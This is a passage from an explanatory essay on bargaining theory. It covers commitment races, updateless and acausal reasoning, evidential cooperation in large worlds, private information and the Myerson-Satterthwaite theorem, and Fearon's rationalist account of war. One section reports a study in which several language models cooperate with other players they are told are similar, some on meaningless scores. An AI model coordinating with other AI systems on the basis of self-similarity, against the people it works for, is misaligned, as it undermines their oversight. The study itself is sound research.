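The participants understood that information could hurt them and that giving it up could lead the other player to cooperate more. They tended to give it up where a rational player would. But the information they gave up was knowledge of the game, and nobody had to decide whether to learn about an opponent's existing commitment. The study therefore supports the reasoning behind a commitment race but doesn't show how often people would enter one.

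### Programs that back down

Bob could also write a program that avoids clashes by itself, so that he doesn't have to look before choosing one. It demands 50, or 30 if 50 is incompatible with what Alice's program demands. Against an opponent whose demand is fixed, this program never does worse than one that always demands 50, and it does better when the opponent demands 70.

But if Alice's program can read Bob's and predict that it will settle for 30, it demands 70. Bob would have got 50 with a program that always demanded 50, and 70 with one that always demanded 70, because Alice's best reply would have been to take whatever was left.

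Suppose a share b of opponents read Bob's program and make the best reply, while the rest have committed blindly to 70. The program that backs down gets 30 from all of them. One that always demands 70 gets 70 from the readers and nothing from the rest, so it does better on average if b is more than 3/7. If the rest have committed blindly to 50 instead, a program that always demands 50 gets 50 from everyone, and one that always demands 70 does better only if b is more than 5/7.

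Alice has the same choice. If both players think that half of all opponents are readers and the other half have committed to 70, each expects 35 from always demanding 70 and 30 from backing down. So both submit the program that always demands 70, and they get nothing because neither program adjusts.

Agents that can read each other's programs can still fail to make compatible demands, because the methods that would reliably prevent a clash also give the other side a reason to ask for more. This doesn't show that a clash is inevitable, or that risking one is always rational. Bob and Alice might avoid one if they reason so similarly that their demands match without either adjusting, or they might find a way to make a clash less harmful.

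### Should we expect an equilibrium?

Game theorists usually predict that rational players will end up in a Nash equilibrium. The demand game has one for each way of dividing the 100 units: 30 and 70, 50 and 50, or 70 and 30. It also has equilibria in which the players randomise and may fail to agree, so predicting equilibrium doesn't rule out conflict. In one of these, each player demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7. Each then gets 30 units on average, and they fail to agree about a third of the time.

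The prediction itself is also open to doubt. Players generally need accurate beliefs about each other to reach an equilibrium, but in a commitment race they may prefer to commit before they have them. If Bob looks at Alice's demand of 70 and asks for 30, they reach the equilibrium he likes least.

It is hard for Alice to know how well Bob's past behaviour predicts what he will do now. His earlier choices depended on what he then believed about other people, and he has probably changed his mind since. He may also have made them when less was at stake, or when a court could enforce the result. These are difficulties for a defender of equilibrium who might argue that rational agents can learn what to expect from each other's past behaviour, although there are formal results in which players do learn their way to an equilibrium.

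Poulsen's experiment offers some support to both sides. Second players moved towards the predicted choice, but they had 15 rounds to do so and saw both demands and their earnings after each one. At the start, most did the opposite of what the theory recommends. An agent that bargains only once over something very important has no practice rounds. First players whose demand was visible to the other player also never came close to the predicted demand of nearly all 100 points.

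Perhaps Alice could predict Bob by imagining what she would do in his position. That works if there is only one rational way to think about the problem. If there are several, agents may fall into groups whose members predict each other well but predict outsiders badly. Two careful reasoners from different groups could then mispredict each other, as Alice and Bob did when she expected him to compromise and he expected an even split.

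In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, players can be unsure about each other's private information, such as how badly the other side needs a deal. But each player still correctly anticipates how the other's strategy depends on that information, whereas Bob is unsure about the strategy itself.

The alternative is to treat Alice's demand as something Bob is uncertain about, like the weather, and ask what he believes about it and why. The calculation with q and r takes this approach. It predicts less than equilibrium analysis does, because almost any pair of demands is possible if the two sides hold suitable beliefs. Predicting more requires reasons to expect some beliefs over others, such as evidence about which kinds of agent tend to survive.

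Thinking about particular beliefs also helps to avoid the overgeneralisation that Bob should never "move second" and should therefore ignore everything Alice does. His reason for not looking at her demand may not apply to an offer to change procedure in a way that would leave both of them better off. He should refuse to read such an offer only if he has some reason to think that reading it, or responding to it, would make her demand more.

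### Do updateless agents escape the race?

Some defenders of updateless decision theory think agents who follow it avoid commitment races. If Bob is updateless, finding out that Alice has committed to 70 doesn't force him to take 30. He does whatever he would have wanted, before finding out, to do in that case, which may be to refuse. At worst, he can act as though he had never found out, so he has no reason to stay ignorant unless someone is willing to take a loss to punish him for what he knows.

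This is a good reply to Alice's penalty for looking, provided she knows what kind of agent Bob is. She gains from asking lookers for 70 only if they give in more than 5/7 of the time. If she knows that Bob will look and still insist on 50, her extra line gets her nothing. If she can see only that somebody read the server, she has to go by how lookers usually behave, and an updateless Bob is worse off because of the ones who give in.

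Critics object that being able to disregard information doesn't tell Bob when to disregard it. He has to decide in advance which facts about Alice his demand will depend on. If it depends on what she does, he avoids more clashes but is easier to exploit. He has to weigh the risk of clashing against the risk of being exploited using his prior beliefs, so the race to commit first remains, but its outcome now depends on those beliefs.

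Suppose Bob is deciding what to do if he sees a demand of 70. He thinks a share s of possible Alices would ask for 50 if his policy were to insist on 50, and for 70 if his policy were to give in. The others would ask for 70 whatever his policy was. A policy of giving in gets him 30 every time, while insisting on 50 gets him 50 × s on average, which is better if s is more than 3/5.

If Bob initially believes that s is 80%, he expects 40 from insisting, so he insists. When he meets an Alice who would have asked for 70 anyway, he refuses, even though he knows that refusing will get him nothing. If s is really only 40%, he averages 20 instead of the 30 he could have had. He could have planned to give in if he found evidence that s was low, but then Alice would have a reason to produce such evidence. He also has to decide from his initial beliefs whether to allow himself this exception.

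Two updateless agents can also clash. DiGiovanni points out that if both refuse to let their demands depend on what the other demands, they are back to playing Chicken with both drivers choosing at once. The more each expects the other to swerve, the more tempted each is to drive straight, and they may start with different beliefs.

DiGiovanni does accept that updatelessness can prevent careless commitments. An agent might decide as a wiser version of its past self would have wanted, and so correct for things its past self had failed to consider. This could help the two AI systems with different definitions of bullying if they clashed only because neither had thought of the other's definition. It wouldn't help if each had considered both definitions and still expected to do better by insisting on its own.

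Agents could compromise by acting on whatever they work out by reasoning, but treating what they observe as an updateless agent would. They would then never have a reason to stop thinking. However, Bob can learn a lot about Alice's likely demand by reasoning about her, without observing anything. If she committed after less thought than Bob, she may be counting on him to work out what she did and adjust to it. Some supporters accept that they will occasionally lose out in this way, and think this is reasonable if it means they never have to be afraid of their own thoughts.

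More intelligent agents might not find the problem easier. Many tasks get easier as an agent becomes more capable, but beating an equally good copy of itself at Go doesn't. Smarter bargainers can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a bit more for themselves. Which ability grows faster may depend on what the agents are like and how they came to bargain with each other.

It is also unclear whether an agent that commits based on its early beliefs would last longer than one that adjusts to others. The first does very well when its beliefs are right, but can lose everything in a single clash when they are wrong. The second avoids such disasters but may lose a little in every bargain. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo says he resolved to be updateless when he first learned about the idea, and was later glad that he had been unable to actually commit to anything.

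### When enough agents resist

Whether Alice gains by demanding 70 depends on how many others will accept 30. Suppose everyone she might meet either accepts 30 or insists on 50. Then r is 1 − q, and demanding 70 is better than demanding 50 only if q is more than 5/7. If more than two in seven (about 29%) insist on 50, she does better by demanding 50, and those who would have accepted 30 get 50 too.

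The share of resisters needed to deter Alice depends on how much she loses in a clash. If a failed deal leads to a fight in which she loses 30 units, 20% is enough. If she still gets 20 units without a deal, it takes 40%. An agent that has little to lose from conflict, or doesn't much mind it, is therefore harder to deter.

Many agents will probably resist exploitation. Few are likely to start out deciding purely by consequences, since evolution and culture both give people habits of standing up to those who exploit them. An agent that does start out that way has a reason to change if it understands commitment races. Societies can also discourage exploitation even when individuals give in. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it.

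However, like refusing threats, resistance doesn't deter someone who has already committed, so an Alice who is bound to demand 70 will clash with every resister she meets. She hasn't exploited Bob, since both get nothing from the clash. If she refuses to revise her beliefs because she fears it would weaken her position, a growing number of resisters won't change her mind either.

Agents might also reduce the danger by carefully choosing the order in which they learn things. Bob could study bargaining in general, including commitment races and different standards of fairness, and put off thinking about what particular opponents are likely to have committed to. He would then know much more when he chose a policy, but little that could make him give way. He can't separate the two kinds of knowledge completely, because the general theory tells him something about what others will do. He also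 has to think of this precaution before he learns too much about Alice, and before she commits without taking the same precaution.

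## Does the leverage exist between agents who never interact?

Suppose Alice and Bob live in galaxies too far apart for any signal to ever pass between them. Neither can hear the other's demands or check whether the other kept a bargain, but each may still care about what happens in the other's galaxy. Alice wants more art. Her galaxy already has plenty, but many of its inhabitants suffer. Bob wants less suffering, and his galaxy has little suffering and hardly any art. If Alice reduced suffering in her galaxy, she would make less art and lose 2 units, but Bob would gain 6. Bob could help her on the same terms. If both help, each gains 4 overall.

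In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) uses a similar pair of agents to argue that they can cooperate without contact. The argument assumes that the universe is big enough to contain many agents who reason alike, as several theories in cosmology imply. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

### Modelling Bob or resembling him

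In acausal trade, Alice and Bob each model the other, predict what the other would do, and act on that prediction. "Acausal" means that neither one's choice causes the other's. This is much like a program game, except that Alice doesn't have a copy of Bob's program. She has to infer from general knowledge that someone like him probably exists, and how he would decide.

If she and Bob can both do that, she has leverage. She might help Bob only if his procedure would help her. She might also insist on better terms, giving 40% of the help she could while he gives all he can. She would then gain 5.2 and he would gain 0.4. If Bob predicts this policy, he can accept it or refuse, and both sides again have a reason to commit first.

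In evidential cooperation, neither agent responds to the other. If Alice and Bob think alike and face similar choices, Alice expects Bob to decide much as she does, so her decision to help is evidence that he helps too. Oesterheld treats this as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents rely on their similarity instead of explicitly modelling each other. This avoids the loop in which Alice models Bob modelling Alice, so the reasoning is much less demanding. Oesterheld thinks humans should reason this way, whereas people usually discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AI.

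In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) sees no principled distinction between the two. To judge how likely Bob is to help if she does, Alice has to work out what he would choose using a decision procedure similar to hers, while he works out the same about her. Her answer may depend on how she has committed to respond to him, so she is already making choices while forming the beliefs that will guide her choice. The difference still matters for leverage because Alice can influence Bob only if his choice depends on a prediction of her policy.

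### When helping pays

Suppose Alice and Bob reason alike, but Bob doesn't predict Alice. Let d be her evidential influence on him, which is the probability that he helps if she helps, minus the probability that he helps if she doesn't. If she helps, she should expect 6d more from him, but she gives up 2, so helping is worthwhile if d exceeds 1/3. In Oesterheld's general version, the benefit of being helped has to exceed what she gives up divided by d.

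| Chance Bob helps if Alice helps | Chance Bob helps if she doesn't | d | Alice's expected gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 | −1.7 |

Bob is most likely to help in the last row, but Alice has the least reason to help him there, because he would probably help her anyway.

A causal decision theorist would never help, but evidential and functional decision theory can both recommend helping. Oesterheld's argument doesn't depend on which of those two is right.

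### Could Alice ask for more?

If Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, she might hope to pick a policy that favours her. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to adopt it. Dennis chose it to benefit himself, and a player called Dana who reasons the same way will make an exception for herself.

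Holding back a little doesn't work either. Suppose Alice can give any fraction of her full help, and Bob's expected help rises by 0.6 percentage points for each point she adds. If she gives 10 points less, she saves 0.2 units but should expect 0.36 fewer units from Bob. With these payoffs, she should help fully if this rate, d, is above 1/3 and not at all if it is below.

When Alice was making Bob an offer, his refusals gave him leverage because she predicted them. Here Bob neither sees nor predicts Alice's decision to withhold help, so it gives him no reason to act differently. Alice can only infer from her decision that he is probably withholding help too.

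The agents Alice helps may not be the ones she hopes will help her. In one of Oesterheld's examples, six people sit in a circle, and each can either take $2 or give $5 to the next person. If they reason alike, each does better by giving. Withholding the $5 would hurt the next person, who has no way to help the person withholding it.

If Alice could rebuild herself so that her choices went against everyone else's, others would help whenever she didn't, but Oesterheld points out that she would also have to help whenever they didn't. If she is already similar to them, her decision to rebuild herself is evidence that they are doing it too. Three or more agents also can't all oppose each other, because if Alice always does the opposite of Bob and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, Alice and Carol must always agree. If n agents each either help or don't, the average covariance between two of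 them (a measure of how far their choices vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero when n is large.

A less obvious way to seek an advantage is to choose a rule that sounds neutral but suits one's own values. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes "Straightforwardists", whose priorities most other cooperators share, and "Complicatedists", whose priorities are unusual and hard to serve. The Straightforwardists may decide that everyone should do whatever benefits the most value systems. They find this crude rule attractive because it favours them, so their choice is little evidence of what the Complicatedists will choose. Each group may think it is following a shared rule when it is following its own interests, and then it won't get the help it expected.

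### One weighted sum

Most cooperators won't face choices as evenly matched as Alice's and Bob's. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose that, at the current level of cooperation, Alice could give Bob 3 more units of utility by giving up 1, while Bob could give her 2 more by giving up 2. If both did so, each would gain 1 unit. Whenever two agents trade off their utilities at different rates like this, some adjustment would help both, if they still have room to adjust. Treutlein shows that an outcome can be efficient only if all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum.

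This also counts against giving extra weight to one's own values. If Alice counted each of Bob's units as a quarter of one of hers, his 6 units would be worth 1.5 to her, and she wouldn't give up 2 of her own to provide them. If Bob reasoned the same way, each would miss out on a gain of 4 units.

The weights are harder to settle. Utilities have no common scale, so adding them up gives more weight to whoever's numbers are larger. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences would then have equal weight, and the millionaire would have no reason to join because she would give up half her resources for very little in return. Oesterheld therefore suggests weights that give everyone the same expected gain from cooperating, but notes that there are several ways to define that gain.

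Treutlein objects that rescaling utilities can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated. It may be better to choose the outcome directly, using a solution from bargaining theory, and then work out the weights that produce it. Treutlein thinks Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the gains, could be a natural choice for agents who cannot talk, because it follows from a few plausible assumptions.

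### Bargaining with unknown values

Alice doesn't know that Bob in particular exists. In Treutlein's model, each player has a type, which describes their values and what they can do. Players know their own type and have beliefs about how common the other types are. Treutlein mostly assumes that utilities add up, so the benefit Alice gets from one distant agent doesn't depend on what the others do. If n is the number of players, the expected utility of a player of type t is

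what the player does for itself + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

where p(t′ | t) is the probability the player gives to another player being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is what a player of type t′ does for one of type t. The sum covers every type, including t. When n is very large, what the player does for itself hardly matters.

Suppose there are only two types, Alice's and Bob's, and everyone will make the same choice about whether to help. Let s be the share of the other players who are of Bob's type. Alice gains 6 from each of them and loses 2 for each player of her own type, because those players help Bob's cause when they could have been making art. She gains overall if 6s > 2(1 − s), which means s must be more than 1/4. Bob likewise has to believe that more than a quarter of the other players are of Alice's type.

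If they agree on the proportions of the two types, both gain as long as neither type makes up more than three quarters of the population. But they may disagree, since each might take their own existence as evidence that their type is common. If each thinks 80% of the others share their values, neither expects to gain on these terms.

The gains can shrink quickly as each type comes to think the other is rarer. If Alice thinks agents like Bob are half as common, she has less reason to help them and may give half as much. If Bob's type does the same, she gets half as much help from half as many agents, or a quarter of what she got before. Stuart Armstrong calls this a "double decrease" in *Acausal trade*. It doesn't happen if agents agree on terms as though they didn't yet know who would exist, but it gets worse if they join only when they expect to gain. In one of Treutlein's examples, where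 each type's utility is the square root of the resources spent on its values, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability each type assigns to the other. They fall more slowly if utility is logarithmic.

Treutlein also asks which outcomes rational agents could sustain. In a dependency equilibrium, players share a belief about how their actions are correlated, and given that belief, no player should expect to do better by acting differently. Both players can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each believes that their own defection would be accompanied by the other's.

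Treutlein proves that any outcome can be stable if it improves on one where each player pursues only their own values. That includes Bob giving full help while Alice gives only 40%. The outcome is stable if each believes that their own departure from it would be evidence that the other gives nothing. Correlation therefore doesn't guarantee fair terms. But Alice can't make Bob accept such a belief by insisting on it, and if they reason alike, she has no reason to hold it herself.

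### Fallbacks and coalitions

Nash's solution needs a disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, but Alice and Bob never hold talks. The obvious candidate is the outcome in which everyone pursues their own values. Another is the outcome in which both carry out their threats from Nash's 1953 model. Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't matter when nobody makes explicit threats, but admits that threats might matter for the same reason bargaining theory does, as a guide to what similar agents would choose. If threats set the disagreement point, some players can end up worse off than if everyone had ignored each other.

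A group of players may also do better by cooperating only among themselves. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol each have a button.

| Who presses | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −$1 | +$3 | −$1 |
| Bob | +$3 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Carol | +$1 | +$1 | −$1 |

If only Alice and Bob press their buttons, each gains $2 and Carol loses $2. If Carol presses hers too, the three gain $3 in total, which they can divide by paying each other. But Alice and Bob won't accept less than $2 each, so Carol would still lose at least $1 and would rather nobody cooperated.

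Alice and Bob have an advantage here because they benefit from pressing their buttons whatever Carol does, so they don't need to threaten her. Carol might still help them if she took helping as evidence that they would compensate her. Finnveden isn't sure this belief would be reasonable.

Treutlein finds that Nash's solution can also give a subgroup a reason to leave. There is always a compromise that no group wants to leave if utilities are additive and each group expects the outsiders to respond as harmfully as they can while still acting efficiently for themselves. If the outsiders instead return to pursuing their own values separately, there may be no such compromise. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using that outcome as the disagreement point.

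### When one side believes it has more influence

So far Alice and Bob have had the same influence on each other. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send her any amount of money. They choose at the same time. Each believes that following a cooperative policy makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it.

If the policy has Bob send t dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5t − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − t. Both gain if t is between $2 and $2.50. At about $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents, and Finnveden suggests this equal split may be the natural choice.

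The terms change if one of them believes more strongly in their own influence. Suppose Bob thinks his influence on Alice is 60 points, while she still thinks hers is 50. If he sends t dollars, he now expects to gain 3 − t, and they gain equally when he sends $2.67. If instead she thinks her influence is 60 points and he thinks his is 50, he sends about $2.19. Whoever believes more in their own influence accepts worse terms, because they expect more in return for each dollar they give up.

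Doubting her influence would get Alice better terms only if Bob's policy depends on her doubts, and he can't observe them. If she talks herself into doubt to get more from him, an agent who reasons like her will probably do the same.

Enough doubt also rules out any deal. When at least one side can adjust how much it gives, Finnveden shows that a deal exists only if

(Alice's influence × Bob's influence) × (Bob's gain ÷ Alice's cost) × (Alice's gain ÷ Bob's cost) > 1.

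In this example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. If both estimates fall to 40 points, the product drops to 0.8 and no deal is possible.

In a large universe, Alice's choice is also evidence about agents who share her values. Finnveden imagines many agents who want paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Elsewhere, equally many agents want staples and can make either for $6. Each agent has an influence of 10 points on agents with the other values and 20 points on agents with its own values.

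When a paperclip lover makes staples, the main drawback is that other paperclip lovers probably do so too. To make up for this, each staple lover has to provide more than two paperclips for every paperclip that a paperclip lover gives up. Staple lovers can provide up to three, because each paperclip given up yields six staples, so both sides gain from any rate between two and three. This range would be the same if every influence were a tenth as large, because only the ratio between the two kinds of influence matters.

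For Alice and Bob, this replaces the rule that d must exceed 1/3. If their types are equally common, Alice's influence on agents like Bob must be more than a third of her influence on agents like herself. For example, an influence of 1 percentage point on Bob's type would be enough if her influence on her own type were 2 points, but not if it were 5.

### Can Alice use the correlation?

Alice's choices may be evidence about other agents for reasons unrelated to this argument. If she helps out of kindness, kind agents elsewhere probably help too. But she can't use this correlation deliberately, because once she helps for the sake of her evidential influence, her choice is evidence mainly about other agents who take such influence seriously. Oesterheld accepts that acting for a particular reason gives an agent no evidence about those who don't know or care about that reason.

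Oesterheld replies that there may be enough agents who do care. Even if 99.99% of agents don't correlate with Alice at all, the rest might number a billion. If each becomes 1% more likely to help when she helps, she should expect 10 million more helpers. This addresses the worry that her influence on any one agent is too small to matter, but not the worry that she has far more influence on agents who share her values, since having more agents of both types leaves the ratio unchanged.

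Another objection is that Alice's knowledge of her own motives could make her final choice uninformative. Eliezer Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem shows how this might happen. People with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but the gum protects them. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of those who don't chew. Under evidential decision theory, chewing seems to be a mistake, because it is a sign of having the gene. The theory's defenders reply that if the gene works by making people want gum, someone who already knows they want gum learns nothing more about their genes by chewing it.

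If that defence is right, it may also count against cooperation. Alice might know that she is generous and likes clever arguments, and these traits might be all she shares with Bob. Helping him would then give her no further evidence about what he does.

Oesterheld answers that the two cases have different structures. The gene is a common cause of the chewing and the disease, whereas Alice and Bob make similar choices because they reason similarly. Alice doesn't know what she will conclude until she finishes reasoning, and her conclusion is evidence about Bob's. This is a good answer if they share the reasoning that determines their choices, but a weaker one if they share only the traits that led them to consider the question.

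Learning about the other side can also weaken the correlation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, 20 similar people play a game in which each can give every other player $2 or keep $5. Each gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone keeps the money. A postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the players tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will keep the money. That player's own choice now provides hardly any further evidence of what the others will do, so keeping the money looks better. If the postal worker tells everyone something like this, nearly everyone keeps the money. An updateless player would still give if giving had been the best policy before hearing the prediction.

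Two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. Alice and Bob could both follow evidential decision theory, but if she estimates her influence at 0.6 and he estimates his at 0.2, she helps and he doesn't. They may also notice different options or stop thinking at different points. Some critics conclude that Alice correlates only with near-copies of herself, who would share her values and have little to trade with her.

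Oesterheld draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Because a decision theory leaves so much unspecified, agents with very different values can use the same one. CLR and Finnveden add that agents in different situations may still face the same abstract choice, such as whether to follow a fair policy of cooperation or pursue only their own values. Alice's decision to be cooperative could then be evidence about Bob's, even if they take quite different actions.

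However, the more abstract the shared decision is, the less it determines the terms. Alice and Bob may both decide to be fair but disagree about what fairness requires. This does less damage here than in the demand game because, if utilities are additive, Alice still benefits from whatever help Bob gives. She loses overall only if his help is worth less to her than the 2 units she spent.

### Language models that know they are similar

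Similarity is easier to study in AI systems, which may run on the same underlying model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how nine language models respond to being told how similar they are to another player. They gave each model similarity scores from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, and recorded ten decisions at each level.

The main game was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The other games were a public goods game with more than two players, a stag hunt (where cooperating benefits a player only if the other player also cooperates), Chicken, and the traveller's dilemma, in which players have an incentive to undercut each other.

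Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

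The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated out of self-interest. As the score rose, more of them argued that a similar player would probably make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's decision as separate from its own, as a causal decision theorist would.

The researchers also built a mathematical model of this reasoning, in which a player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b. For Alice and Bob, the model gives the same threshold of 1/3. In the researchers' version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the model's only equilibrium if b is above 1/2.

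Similarity encouraged cooperation less when there were more than two players. In the stag hunt and Chicken, it mostly affected decisions when the score was low. Some models also cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference.

The models weren't good at judging whether a score meant anything. When the researchers said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted it, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A model that responds this way could cooperate with a player that has no tendency to choose as it does.

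The researchers also calculated similarity scores for five of the models from their answers to existing tests, then had them play each other. With scores based on moral questions or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gains from cooperation. They achieved almost none with scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, because their answers differed so much. When the models judged their similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations on that exam, they gave much higher scores and achieved about 62% of the gains.

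These results show that many language models will cooperate with a player they believe is similar. They provide little evidence about leverage, because all five games are symmetric and the researchers didn't test whether a model could use similarity to get a larger share.

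## How does private information change the bargaining?

Even agents who meet often have to guess what the others value, because each knows things about its own position that the others can't see. Suppose Bob can work with Carol if he makes no deal with Alice. Carol will pay him either 20 or 50 units. Bob knows which, but Alice knows only that the probability of 20 is t. She makes him one offer of a share of 100 units, and he accepts if it is at least as much as Carol would pay.

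An offer of 50 always succeeds and leaves Alice 50. An offer of 20 leaves her 80, but only if Carol is paying 20, so it brings her 80t on average. Alice therefore does better with the low offer if t is above 5/8. If t is 70%, she offers 20 and expects 56.

Three times in ten, Bob can get 50 from Carol. He takes it and Alice gets nothing, although Bob and Alice would both have preferred a deal that gave him 55 and her 45. Each failure wastes 50 units, which averages to 15 across all bargains. These losses occur even though Bob hasn't committed himself to anything and Alice hasn't misjudged the odds.

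If t is below 5/8, Alice offers everyone 50. A weak Bob, whose outside option is worth 20, then gets 30 units more than he would if she knew he was weak.

### Why Alice can't just ask

Bob could tell Alice that Carol will pay him 50. But if Alice responded by raising her offer to 50, a weak Bob would say the same and gain 30 units. Alice therefore learns nothing from the statement and still offers 20. Game theorists call statements like this, which the speaker can make without penalty and nobody can check, cheap talk.

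*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) proves a similar result for a state that demands territory from another, which alone knows its costs of fighting and either gives in or goes to war. Letting the second state make an announcement first changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, at least in equilibria where the first state doesn't choose its demand at random. Cheap talk can matter in other kinds of bargaining, for instance by showing that one side is willing to negotiate seriously.

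A costly signal can be more informative. If Bob visibly threw away 31 units, Alice could conclude that he was strong, since a weak Bob wouldn't give up 31 units to gain 30. But a strong Bob wouldn't do it either, because Alice would respond by offering him 50, which he can get from Carol anyway.

Proof has a similar drawback. A strong Bob would gain nothing by showing Alice a written offer from Carol. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines cases like this, in which one side would use the evidence to offer the other just enough to keep it in the deal. In some equilibria, being able to show evidence leaves the informed side worse off. Suppose t is 50%, so Alice would offer everyone 50. If every strong Bob shows her Carol's offer, she can infer that a Bob who shows nothing is weak, and offer him 20. A strong Bob can gain from his evidence only if Alice commits to better terms before he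 shows it.

### Hidden facts and hidden strategies

If Bob turns down 20, Alice may not know whether he has a better offer or is following a rule against accepting low offers. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, distinguish uncertainty about "fundamentals", such as costs and valuations, from uncertainty about the other side's strategy.

Learning a bargainer's decision procedure doesn't necessarily reveal their private information, or vice versa. Suppose Alice reads Bob's program and finds that it accepts any offer at least as good as Carol's. If she doesn't know Carol's offer, she still can't tell whether to offer 20 or 50. If she instead sees that Carol offered 20 but can't read the program, she knows that 25 would benefit Bob, but not whether he would hold out for 40.

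Facts known to only one side can prevent a deal even when each side knows exactly how the other would act on any given set of facts. In the commitment race, by contrast, the main problem was that strategies were hidden.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

In the example with Carol, a rule that always gave Bob 50 would prevent every failure. When t is 70%, Alice offers 20 instead because she expects to get more that way. When both sides have private information, there may be no rule that prevents every failure.

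Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with a single indivisible object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The two valuations are independent. Each can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout.
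- The two intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the buyer values the object more than the seller does.
- Both traders are risk-neutral, and the value they put on the object doesn't depend on how much money they have.
- Each trader must expect at least to break even, whatever their own valuation, since otherwise they would refuse to take part.
- Nobody outside the trade subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure, however many offers and counteroffers it allows, has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. Any equilibrium of any procedure has the same results as an equilibrium in which both traders honestly report their valuations to a mediator, who then applies a fixed rule. It is therefore enough to show that no such rule works.

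Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If they trade whenever the buyer values the object more, their combined gain averages $16.67. But the seller is tempted to overstate their valuation and the buyer to understate theirs. For honesty to be worthwhile under this rule, each must expect to gain at least $16.67. The total of $33.33 is twice what the trade creates, so an outsider would have to supply the other $16.67.

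Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least $25 above the seller's. In one such procedure, each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 bids about $48, so they miss a trade worth $20. This procedure misses 44% of worthwhile trades, but most of those are worth little, so it loses only about 16% of the possible gains.

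In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) still treats the theorem as the seminal result on how private information hinders agreement. But the theorem holds only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is then efficient. Bob's outside option also has only two possible values, so the theorem doesn't apply to him. Efficient trade may also be possible when the two valuations are correlated, because each side's information then helps to check the other's.

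### War between rational states

Fearon asks why rational states would ever fight, given that war destroys some of what they could have divided. In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

If each state were certain of victory, war would seem worth $80 to each, and no split could satisfy both. But Fearon argues that rational states with the same information should agree on the odds. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, and they could avoid a war by sharing it, so we still need to explain why they don't.

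In "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon argues that private information can lead to war because each side has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength or resolve to get better terms, or hide its strength if revealing it would help an enemy attack. His other main explanation for war is that states sometimes can't commit to keeping a deal. For example, a rising power can't credibly promise not to demand more later.

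In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warnings had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to issue them even if it was bluffing. The German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon uses the 1904 case to show how military secrecy can sustain a disagreement about relative strength.

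Mobilising troops can be more convincing than a warning because it makes war more likely, and a less determined state might not take that risk.

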